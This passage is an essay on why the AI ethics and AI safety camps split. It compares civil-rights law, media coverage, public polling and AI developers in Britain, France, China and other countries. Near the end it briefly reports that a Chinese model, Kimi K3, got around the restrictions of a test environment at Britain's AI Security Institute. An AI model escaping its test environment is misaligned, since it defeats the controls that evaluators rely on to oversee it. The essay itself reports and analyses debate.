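The tradition also holds that people who suffer a wrong should have a say in defining it, so the argument is partly about who belongs to the safety camp. Bristow and colleagues quote critics who think elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them as soon as it reached everybody else. To such critics, "humanity" sounds like a way to avoid asking who gets hurt first. American history gives them some grounds for suspicion, since institutions that claimed to speak for everyone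 often excluded Black people and women.

People in the safety camp answer that extinction would kill the members of every disadvantaged group along with everyone else, so the rich are not the only ones with a stake in preventing it. According to Bristow and colleagues, some compare working only on biased software to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. People in the camp also argue that an audit finds a harm only after it has happened, so audits can't protect against a disaster that leaves no survivors.

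The AI safety camp can also answer in the civil-rights tradition's own terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, describes future people as disenfranchised because they can't vote, lobby or protest. On this view, they are the largest group without a voice. Critics can reply that people who don't yet exist, unlike Black defendants in Florida, can't contradict those who claim to represent them.

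Engineers raise a more practical objection. Roytburg and Miller note that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a system. That is a fair complaint about some writing in AI ethics, but it doesn't fit the civil-rights part of the field well, because the four-fifths rule is far more specific than most proposals for controlling superhuman AI.

These differences explain well why the two camps misunderstand each other. They explain hostility only on the further assumption that attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other. Civil-rights lawyers have no general objection to preventing disasters, and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed both safe systems and protection from discrimination among its principles.

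### Whether the tradition is peculiar to the United States

The British home secretary Roy Jenkins learned about the *Griggs* case on a visit to the United States, and Parliament banned "indirect discrimination" by sex in 1975 and by race in 1976. The European Union later adopted the same idea and since 2000 has required every member state to ban indirect racial discrimination. German and French law therefore contain something close to disparate impact, but other principles dominate in both countries, and neither makes it easy to count outcomes by race.

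In Germany the starting point is usually data protection. In a 1983 ruling on a national census, the Federal Constitutional Court held that human dignity and the free development of personality give people a right to decide what happens to their own data. EU data protection law reflects a similar concern and restricts important decisions made by machines alone. In a 2023 case against the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The claimant didn't need to show that SCHUFA scored any group lower. A score that treated every group alike could still break this law, even though an American civil-rights audit would find nothing wrong with it.

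France has gone furthest in refusing to count people by race. Its constitution promises equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of discrimination may use objective facts, such as a person's place of birth, but may not sort people by race or ethnic origin. No French journalist could repeat ProPublica's count from official records, because the records don't include race. French critics of algorithms use other categories. In 2024, for example, a coalition challenged the family-benefits agency's fraud-risk scores for targeting disabled people and single mothers.

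Europeans can reach many of the ethics camp's concerns without drawing on American civil-rights thinking, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. The United States seems distinctive in combining racial statistics, open records and a long history of lawsuits over racial disparities.

This influence shows in the research literature. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined all 416 papers published at FAccT from 2018 to 2022. They could identify the home countries of the people studied in 128 of them. Of these 128 papers, 84% covered only people from Western countries, and 63% covered only people from the United States. Americans appeared in 106 papers, Germans in 20, Britons in 12 and Indians in 8. The German figure is misleading because 13 of those 20 papers reused one old dataset of loan applicants.

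ProPublica's Florida records alone appeared in 21 papers, or about one in six. That is strong evidence of American influence, but some researchers may have chosen the records for convenience. About 70% of the papers relied entirely on ready-made datasets, and a researcher in Zurich can download the records as easily as one in New York. Septiandri and colleagues counted the people in the data, which doesn't show whether the researchers thought like civil-rights lawyers.

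### What happens to the method in India

India is a better test than Europe because it has its own powerful tradition of justice between groups. Its constitution lets the state reserve places for Dalits (the lowest-ranked group in the caste system), indigenous peoples and other disadvantaged groups. These quotas can range from 30% to 80%, depending on the policy. India goes further than the United States in this respect, since the American Supreme Court has banned many kinds of quota.

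Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them in India, and reviewed how Indian companies and authorities use AI. They found that American fairness methods often failed there. Caste and religion matter at least as much as race and sex, but a surname may be a better clue to them than skin colour. A postcode is a weaker clue to a person's background than in a segregated American city, because slums and expensive houses often stand side by side. About half the population had no internet access, and many women borrowed phones from male relatives, so a record might not describe the person it named.

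Copying a Western remedy for bias could also fail in India. A face-recognition service for police in eight Indian states tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed suggested quotas as an Indian way to make algorithms fairer.

Yet India had produced much less scrutiny of algorithms than the United States. Of 138 papers at the 2019 and 2020 FAccT conferences, only one, a study of predictive policing in Delhi, dealt substantially with a non-Western setting. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute the American successes to public data, freedom-of-information laws, an active press and companies that respond to complaints, all of which they found much weaker in India. A strong belief in group justice was evidently not enough, and the American ethics camp also needed Florida's open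 records and reporters with time to read them.

### One camp, and mostly one country

The civil-rights explanation covers only the ethics camp, which is its biggest weakness. The history of Title VII does not explain why Yudkowsky or Bostrom began to worry about superhuman AI, or why anyone paid them to do so. The rationalist explanation does not account for the ethics camp, so neither can fully explain the split.

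Civil-rights thinking doesn't account for the whole ethics camp either. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Bristow and colleagues give a similar list, and neither list includes civil-rights law. A philosopher writing about the meaning of consent, or a sociologist studying the workers who label training data, may draw very little on the four-fifths rule.

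Britain is the hardest case for this explanation because, on paper, it has most of what an American-style ethics camp would need. It adopted the American idea early, its census has asked about ethnicity since 1991, and the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not properly checked whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex.

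But the best-known British quarrel over an algorithm was about schools and social class. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting exams, the exam regulator used a formula to set their grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed, and pupils at private schools fared better than those at large state colleges. Ministers abandoned the grades within days, after protests rather than a discrimination ruling. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the leading British AI ethics organisation, was set up by the Nuffield Foundation, a social-policy charity, rather than by a civil-rights movement.

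Relative to population, British people appear in FAccT studies only a little more than half as often as Americans. If civil-rights thinking drove the split, Britain should have a milder split. Nobody has measured the split country by country, so that prediction is untested. British researchers may also have picked up American ideas by reading American papers, in which case a shared language would explain much of the split in Britain.

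## The case that English-language media and public opinion made the split

British and American researchers read the same newspapers and argue on the same social networks, so a quarrel that starts in one country reaches the other within hours. According to the media explanation, these shared media turned two research fields into opponents. Reporters would rather cover a fight than a difference of emphasis, and only a few outlets reach both camps, among them the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Nature* and the social network X, formerly Twitter. A researcher who attacks the other camp is more likely to get noticed there than one who describes her own work. After a public attack, her allies expect her to stay on their side, and newcomers learn about AI's dangers as a choice between the two camps.

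Several polls suggest that English speakers are unusually pessimistic about AI. That pessimism would give editors a reason to print alarming stories and give both camps a large audience to compete for.

At most, this accounts for the hostility, since ethics researchers had their own conference five years before the quarrel became front-page news.

### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause made headlines around the world at the end of March 2023, partly because Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The letter discussed extinction, and also whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda or take over all the jobs. The first research it cited included "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google.

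Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote that paper, replied on 31 March on the website of Gebru's institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms: the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them responsible for the results.

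The four authors also wrote that they were dismayed by the letter's positive media coverage. They were responding to the newspapers as well as to the Future of Life Institute, as the media explanation would predict.

The same week, *Time* published an essay by Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter brought up the essay at a White House briefing the next day. People following the story that week would have read mostly the most opposed positions, and very little from the many researchers in between.

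A second statement followed in May, when the Center for AI Safety called in a single sentence for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

Some editors then took sides. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how society should assess such risks, discusses two examples. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* described extinction as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from the fringes of tech culture. The *Nature* headline presents the two concerns as alternatives, although a reader could easily share both.

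But the press didn't invent the disagreement. Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, and the law professor Ryan Calo had complained in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about AI's distant future were distracting researchers from systems already in use. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, from 2022, made a milder version of the same complaint, saying that Tegmark and Bostrom had written "wonderful stories" about superhuman AI, which made the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere.

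The tone in 2022 was friendlier than in the reply of March 2023. News coverage is one possible reason, but OpenAI had also released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT brought new interest and investment, which made more people worry about extinction. The release could equally have increased both news coverage and hostility between the camps, without either causing the other. AI suddenly mattered to governments and investors, so each camp had more to gain from being heard and more to lose if the other was heard.

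### What newspapers print about AI's dangers

If English-language newspapers caused the split by publishing so many predictions of doom, a count of articles should show it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest such count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a global news database for online articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning. They then lost about three quarters of the articles to paywalls and dead links. Using a language model, they found that 16,312 of the remaining 42,853 articles, from 27 countries, mentioned harms.

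The model also sorted the harms into categories. An article could count in several:

| Type of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related harm, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Harm to thinking and mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
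| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, almost twice the share that mentioned existential risk. The ethics camp's complaint that extinction dominates the news is therefore hard to defend for ordinary reporting, though a few front-page stories may matter more than hundreds of short items. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1%) than left-leaning outlets (6.8%).

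The regional results look useful for comparing countries. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles from Europe, which had the highest share along with the Middle East. It appeared least often in articles from Africa. North America therefore had a lower share than Europe, although the United States is supposed to have one of the deepest splits.

But Allaham and colleagues searched only for articles in English, which excluded coverage in *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, and the European figure probably depends heavily on British and Irish outlets. The study can't show whether French or German readers hear less about extinction. They also compared six countries, again using only English-language coverage. Their work does show that how often English-language outlets write about extinction varies by region, so language alone doesn't determine it.

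The differences between regions are also small compared with the errors in the sorting. When the researchers checked the language model against 1,060 harms that two of them had labelled by hand, it put nearly 15% in a plainly wrong category. A gap of two percentage points could come partly from such mistakes.

Comparisons across languages are rare. According to Allaham and colleagues, most earlier studies looked at one Western country or compared the United States with Britain or China. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) is an exception. It uses 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Spain, published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release.

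Sanguinetti and Palomo gave each headline a score for "AI anxiety", built from nine features. A headline scored higher if it made AI the one doing something, gave it a human verb, mentioned an uprising or another threat, or referred to an uncertain future. Question marks and words like "you" raised the score as well, because they are typical of clickbait. Names of real people and places lowered it. These are the newspapers in order, from most to least anxious:

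| Position | Newspaper | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Manchester Evening News* | English |
| 2 | *The Guardian* | English |
| 3 | *The New York Times* | English |
| 4 and 5 | *Ouest France* and *Münchner Merkur* | French and German |
| 6 and 7 | *San Francisco Chronicle* and *El País* | English and Spanish |
| 8 | *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | German |
| 9 | *Le Monde* | French |
| 10 | *La Voz de Galicia* | Spanish |

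The three highest-scoring newspapers are all in English, which is the most direct support any study gives the media explanation. The fourth English-language newspaper, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, doesn't fit that explanation, because it is the local paper of OpenAI and Anthropic but scored lower than regional papers in Brittany and Munich.

The trend over time also fits this explanation poorly. Anxiety rose by 61% in the five regional papers after ChatGPT appeared, but fell by 7% in the five national ones. Headlines became slightly calmer in both the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, the two papers in the sample that people in both camps are most likely to read, in the months when the camps began attacking each other in public. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes coverage of the letter calling for a pause but almost none of the statement on extinction.

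The score is a rough measure. Its components are only loosely related, with a reliability of 0.59, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A chatty headline about using ChatGPT to plan a holiday could gain points for its question mark and the word "you". The *Guardian* writes for a worldwide online audience and *La Voz de Galicia* for readers in north-western Spain, and this difference affects their headlines regardless of language. Positive headlines also outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT.

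Neither team measured how often journalists set the two camps against each other, which matters most to this explanation. An article that quoted Gebru against Yudkowsky would count as a story about existential risk, discrimination or both, and so would an article that treated the two subjects as parts of one problem. Someone could test the explanation properly by counting stories about the quarrel in several languages, starting well before 2023, and checking whether researchers' attacks on each other came before or after the coverage.

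### Whether English speakers are gloomier

The best evidence that English-speaking countries are more pessimistic about AI comes from a YouGov poll of nine Western countries in August 2025. Only 25–28% of people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain and 42% in Denmark. Between 31% and 36% of people in the four English-speaking countries expected more drawbacks, compared with 14–27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The pattern held across most of the 17 areas of life the poll covered. On job security, for example, the share of Britons who saw a good effect was 56 points below the share who saw a bad one, while in Spain it was 10 points above.

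The polling company Mandate found something similar in 2026, when it questioned nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. According to a commentary in Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in the seven continental countries. In France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know. Part of the gap therefore exists because many people on the continent are undecided about AI rather than optimistic about it.

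Ipsos, which polled 30 countries in 2025, also found the most nervousness in English-speaking countries, with continental Europeans less nervous but not especially excited.

The Pew Research Center's results are less tidy. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and also how much they had heard about it:

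| Country | More concerned | More excited | Have heard or read a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 45% |
| Australia | 49% | 13% | 44% |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 34% |
| Canada | 45% | 9% | 41% |
| Britain | 39% | 13% | 41% |
| Spain | 39% | 19% | 30% |
| France | 35% | 15% | 52% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 14% |

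On a simple average, 46% of people in the four mainly English-speaking countries were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 37% in the nine countries of continental Europe that Pew polled. The difference is real, but Italians were as worried as Americans, and Britons no more worried than Spaniards. In the YouGov poll, Spaniards were the most positive about AI, so the wording of the question evidently affects the answers a great deal.

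Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows how much a survey's design can matter within one country. When Pew recently offered Americans a middle answer, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. All five American surveys Roser compared still found more negative views than positive. Americans are clearly pessimistic, but the size of the gap between them and other nations depends on the questionnaire.

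Two more polls from 2026 make the pattern less clear. Gallup asked people in 37 countries how they felt about AI, and Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern overall. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that negative feelings were ahead in only three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. English is an official language in all of these except the Netherlands. But Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for France or Germany, so he couldn't tell whether the worry was specific to English speakers or common across the West.

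The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Americans and Canadians were the most likely to think AI would make society worse, followed by the French, ahead of the British and the Germans. Nigeria, where English is the official language, was the most optimistic country.

Nigeria and India both have large English-language newspapers, but people in neither country are especially worried about AI, which counts against the idea that English itself spreads gloom. Wealth fits the global pattern better. A newer Pew survey of 37 countries also found that concern is especially widespread in richer ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). But wealth can't explain why Germans are calmer than Americans, so language or something that goes with it may still play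 a part among rich countries.

### Whether the news is what worries them

A difference between countries doesn't show that journalists caused it. Pew's figures on how much people have heard about AI are the closest thing to a test, and they don't fit the idea that heavy coverage made people pessimistic. The French and Germans were more likely than Americans or Britons to have heard a lot about AI, yet they were less concerned. Within many countries, too, people who have heard a lot are more likely to be excited, according to *Concern and excitement about AI*, a chapter of the Pew report by Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025).

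The news could still have an effect. People can learn about AI from colleagues or by using it, and young people, who tend to be more enthusiastic, have usually heard more about it. French and German readers may hear as much about AI but in a calmer tone, as the scores for *Le Monde* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* suggest. But the quantity of AI news can't be what makes English speakers gloomy.

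There are other possible explanations. The commentary in Social Europe mentions that the continent lacks leading AI labs, and that 63% of Americans think a data centre next door would be bad news. In European countries, the share was between a third and half as high. The commentary also notes that about 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. People may warm to AI by using it, or avoid it because they dislike it. Diego-Rosell said Gallup's data could not settle this either.

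Nationality explains little of the variation in attitudes to AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5–7% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest was between people in the same country. In Britain, Pew found that 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, a wider gap than the one between Britain and Germany.

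### A worried country is not a divided one

Even if English speakers were far more pessimistic about AI than everyone else, that wouldn't explain why two groups of worried people turned against each other. Someone who thinks AI will do more harm than good could support the ethics camp, the safety camp, both or neither. Public worry arguably gives the camps a reason to cooperate, because together they would have a chance to win stricter laws.

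What people worry about is more relevant than how much they worry. YouGov asked respondents to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% in each country included AI, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. The share choosing AI fell within that narrow range in Spain and Denmark as well as in Britain and the United States. English speakers' pessimism about AI evidently mostly concerns things other than extinction, such as jobs.

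The question measures how AI compares with other dangers, so a person could think AI quite likely to cause a disaster and still leave it off a list headed by nuclear war. According to GZERO Media, Public First's respondents often described a future in which AI "takes control", and their most common fears included loss of human control, unemployment and misuse by criminals. Members of the public apparently don't feel they have to choose between the subjects the two camps study.

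Where public opinion on AI is starting to divide, it is dividing along lines other than ethics and safety. As many as 57% of progressive voters in Britain and the United States told Mandate that AI was harmful, whereas similar voters in Spain, Poland and Hungary were mostly positive or neutral. The commentary in Social Europe urges the European left not to import an "Anglo-American culture war" over AI, by which it means a contest between left and right over whether to welcome AI at all. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's similar warning concerns the debate about existential risk. The ethics and safety camps would mostly be on the same side of the contest Social Europe describes, since both want tighter control over AI companies.

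### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

If talk of extinction distracted ordinary readers from present harms, as many in the ethics camp fear, every story about one camp's concerns would cost the other camp support, and the two would have good reason to fight over the news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three experiments on a total of 10,800 people:

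- In February 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans.
- In May they recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- In June they recruited another 4,800 Americans to check the earlier results.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants of each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what harm AI was capable of causing, how likely that harm was and how serious it would be.

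The headlines about extinction raised fears of extinction, as one would expect. In the first experiment, readers rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale than the group that read nothing, and in the third, 0.25 points higher. But their worries about present harms did not shrink. They rated AI's capability to cause those harms slightly higher too, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be chance given how many things the researchers tested.

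The second experiment had one contrary result: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment repeated the question with more American participants and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The dip therefore looks like a fluke, though the third experiment had no British participants.

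In every group in the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Gilardi concluded that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

These results undermine the idea that the public is split, because the participants lived in the United States and Britain, where the camps argue most. They seem to worry about both kinds of risk at once. If years of newspaper quarrels had taught them to see the two as rivals, reminding them of one should have made them play down the other. The rivalry appears to exist mainly among activists and experts who have devoted their careers to one of these risks.

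The experiments are less conclusive about distraction in general. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from following the news for years. They could also give every danger a high rating, whereas legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

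Whether talk of extinction distracts from current harms may depend largely on how people talk about it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concedes that it could distract if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't yet exist and openly plays down current harms. Tegmark came close to doing the last of these in 2023, when he brushed aside a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Most of the headlines an ordinary reader sees probably don't play down current harms in this way.

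### The audience that matters

Defenders of the media explanation can drop the claim about public opinion and keep the rest. Newspapers might divide a few thousand researchers and campaigners without affecting anyone else, because these people closely follow coverage of their field and know the people quoted in it. This narrower version fits the evidence that researchers quarrel far more in the press and on social media than in their papers.

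The media explanation would also account for how a difference over research priorities became personal. Referees can ask for an insult to be removed from a conference paper, but an editor who commissions an opinion piece may want it left in, and a post on X can reach thousands of people before its author has second thoughts. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this, because they showed people stories about one danger at a time and never an article in which the two camps attacked each other. An experiment that showed such articles to AI researchers could test whether reading about the quarrel makes them less willing to work with the other side.

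The narrower version has its own problem, because many AI researchers in Paris, Berlin and Beijing also read *Nature* and follow the same American colleagues online. If a quarrel in English were enough to divide the experts who read it, it should have divided them too. Defenders would have to add that researchers mostly fight where they have something to gain. A German professor who wants to influence the Bundestag needs German newspapers and allies, and winning an argument with Yudkowsky on X would help little with that.

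## France and China, which have AI developers but not the English language

Mistral is based in Paris, ByteDance and Moonshot in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou. People in these cities argue about AI mainly in French or Chinese. If a nearby lab were enough to split people who worry about AI, all three cities should have ethics and safety camps that keep apart and attack each other. If the split depends on English-language newspapers and forums, it should be weak or missing there.

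France and China differ from the United States and Britain in more than language. France has few domestic donors for AI safety, and the Chinese government limits who may campaign in public.

### Whether Mistral is near enough to the frontier

Three French researchers, one from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in April 2023. By the following summer investors had valued it at $2 billion, Pouget (2024) reports in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. Pouget considered France a credible developer but far from a leading one. He cited a Stanford ranking that put France third for the number of notable models, behind the United States and China. Mistral's models have never caught up with the best American ones.

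Paris is a better test of the lab-location explanation than it would be with Mistral alone, because foreign AI companies also work there. When the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) announced its launch, it listed Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies with offices or research centres in France. Meta opened its Paris lab in 2015, so French researchers could work for a major AI company eight years before the quarrel of 2023. Paris resembles a smaller London, so if the lab-location explanation is right, there should be at least a mild split there.

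But researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction had much less reason to see the Paris labs of Mistral and Meta as places to prevent it than they had with Anthropic or DeepMind. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared talk of artificial general intelligence to talk of creating God, in whom he doesn't believe. Yann LeCun, the French scientist who started Meta's AI research lab, has ridiculed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. If the French split is milder, the beliefs of the people who ran the labs could explain that as well as language does.

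### Who works on AI's dangers in France

French scrutiny of algorithms grew largely out of data protection and digital rights, partly because French law makes it hard to compare outcomes by race. The data protection authority, CNIL, was founded in 1978 and published a report on the ethics of algorithms in 2017. In 2019 the government set up a national committee on digital ethics. Both are public bodies, while the best-known campaign group, La Quadrature du Net, relies largely on individual donations. It was among the organisations that challenged the family-benefits agency's fraud scores in 2024. None of the three needed a frontier lab nearby, because the systems they scrutinise mostly belong to government agencies or large foreign platforms.

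The safety groups are much younger. EffiSciences, an association founded by students at France's elite *écoles normales supérieures*, set up CeSIA in the spring of 2024. CeSIA started with eight employees and offered accredited university courses on AI safety and a ten-day training camp called ML4Good. It also advised French YouTubers, and one of their videos reached three million views. Pause IA is smaller and more confrontational. It is the French branch of PauseAI, a campaign started in the Netherlands in 2023 for an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems.

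CeSIA's money came mostly from abroad. The funders it named in its announcement include Longview Philanthropy in London, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the German charity Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation. It named no French foundation. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the training camps.

The sums are also small. In late 2025, CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* asked for at least $150,000 to campaign for an international agreement on what AI must never do. With a month left, the appeal had raised nothing on the site where it was posted. The centre has hardly grown, since its director leads a team of seven, according to *CV Segerie 2026*. It recruits beyond France, and its job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, told applicants they didn't need to speak French.

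This history supports philanthropy and the rationalist and effective altruist networks as explanations better than it supports lab location. A student association and foreign donors brought an organised safety camp to Paris, and Mistral's founders had no part in it.

CeSIA has tried to work with people outside the safety camp. Its round tables brought together Mistral, the data-protection regulator CNIL, the national cybersecurity agency and the OECD. Its presentations favor failures that researchers have already demonstrated over theoretical arguments such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. This removes one of the ethics camp's main complaints, that the safety camp argues from speculation. However, attending a round table does not commit CNIL to an alliance, and CNIL is a regulator rather than a campaign group such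 as La Quadrature.

The hostility has spread to France. In *Les Prophètes de l'IA* (2024), the journalist Thibault Prévost accused Silicon Valley of selling the public an apocalypse. But his main targets were in California, and no dispute between French ethics and safety groups has become as prominent as the one over the 2023 open letter.

### The Paris summit

In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including France and China, signed a declaration about the dangers of the most advanced models. France hosted the third meeting in the series, in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit.

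Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on extreme risks, described the result in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The organisers moved discussion of an international scientific report on AI safety to a back room, and companies presented their safety plans in hotels around the city. Present harms also got little attention. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and the European Commission followed with a €200 billion fund.

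The summit suited a position France had held for some time. A government commission on AI, led by the person who later organised the summit, had largely dismissed extreme risks as hype, according to Pouget. It suspected that American companies and officials were using these risks to justify rules that would keep out competitors. For example, it described a US order requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models as an attempt to slow down other countries and spy on their businesses. The commission was more worried about concentrated power, lost jobs and the erasure of languages and cultures than about extreme risks.

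Some of those worries are close to the ethics camp's, but the commission wanted more French AI, which is a different aim from holding developers to account. France had also nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. Official French debate is mainly between people who want to restrain AI and people who fear that restraint would leave France dependent on American companies. France still paid some attention to safety, creating a national institute for AI evaluation and security ten days before the summit, according to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

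A country can be divided over whether to put AI's risks or innovation first while the people who worry about risk also disagree among themselves, as in the United States. Its vice-president, JD Vance, told the same summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, while the American ethics and safety camps continued to disagree at home. The summit is therefore evidence of what the French government wanted, but not of how French critics of AI relate to one another.

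English-speaking commentators did interpret the summit in terms of their own dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Tegmark complained that Paris had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed the chance to marginalise existential risk for good and called it a distraction from real dangers. Yet the real dangers he listed were biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and many people in the safety camp work on the first two. He also worried that governments might now neglect algorithmic bias. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to keep the subjects apart, arguing that a future summit on both extreme risks and social harms would probably increase tension between the communities devoted to them.

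### Why the French camps may be quiet

The French safety camp may get along with the ethics camp mainly because it is new and weak. CeSIA opened a year after the open letter of 2023, when its founders could already see how the quarrel had hurt both sides. With a team of seven, it needs allies. It also has little of the money and influence that made Gebru's objections urgent.

If that is right, the calm in France has little to do with the French language and might not last if CeSIA had fifty staff and influence with the government. The centre is already reaching larger institutions. In May 2026, it and the Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on international cooperation, were consulting research funders for their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*.

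### China's labs

China is a stronger test of lab location because its developers are closer to the frontier than Mistral is. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) names nine leading companies, which have their headquarters in four cities:

- **Beijing:** Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.AI.
- **Hangzhou:** Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- **Shanghai:** MiniMax and StepFun.
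- **Shenzhen:** Tencent.

French and Chinese models raise the same control problems as American ones. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

These companies disclose little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models they had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), nine of which had results available by the day of release. Companies may run tests without publishing them, as DeepSeek reportedly does. But unpublished tests don't create a public body of research or well-known safety teams that outsiders hope to join, and labs in San Francisco and London strengthened the safety camp by creating both.

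### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The newsletter ChinAI translated it as "AI Safety/Security" in the title of a Chinese report on the subject. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* could mean that a model will obey its operators, that hackers can't steal it, or that it won't help anyone criticise the Communist Party.

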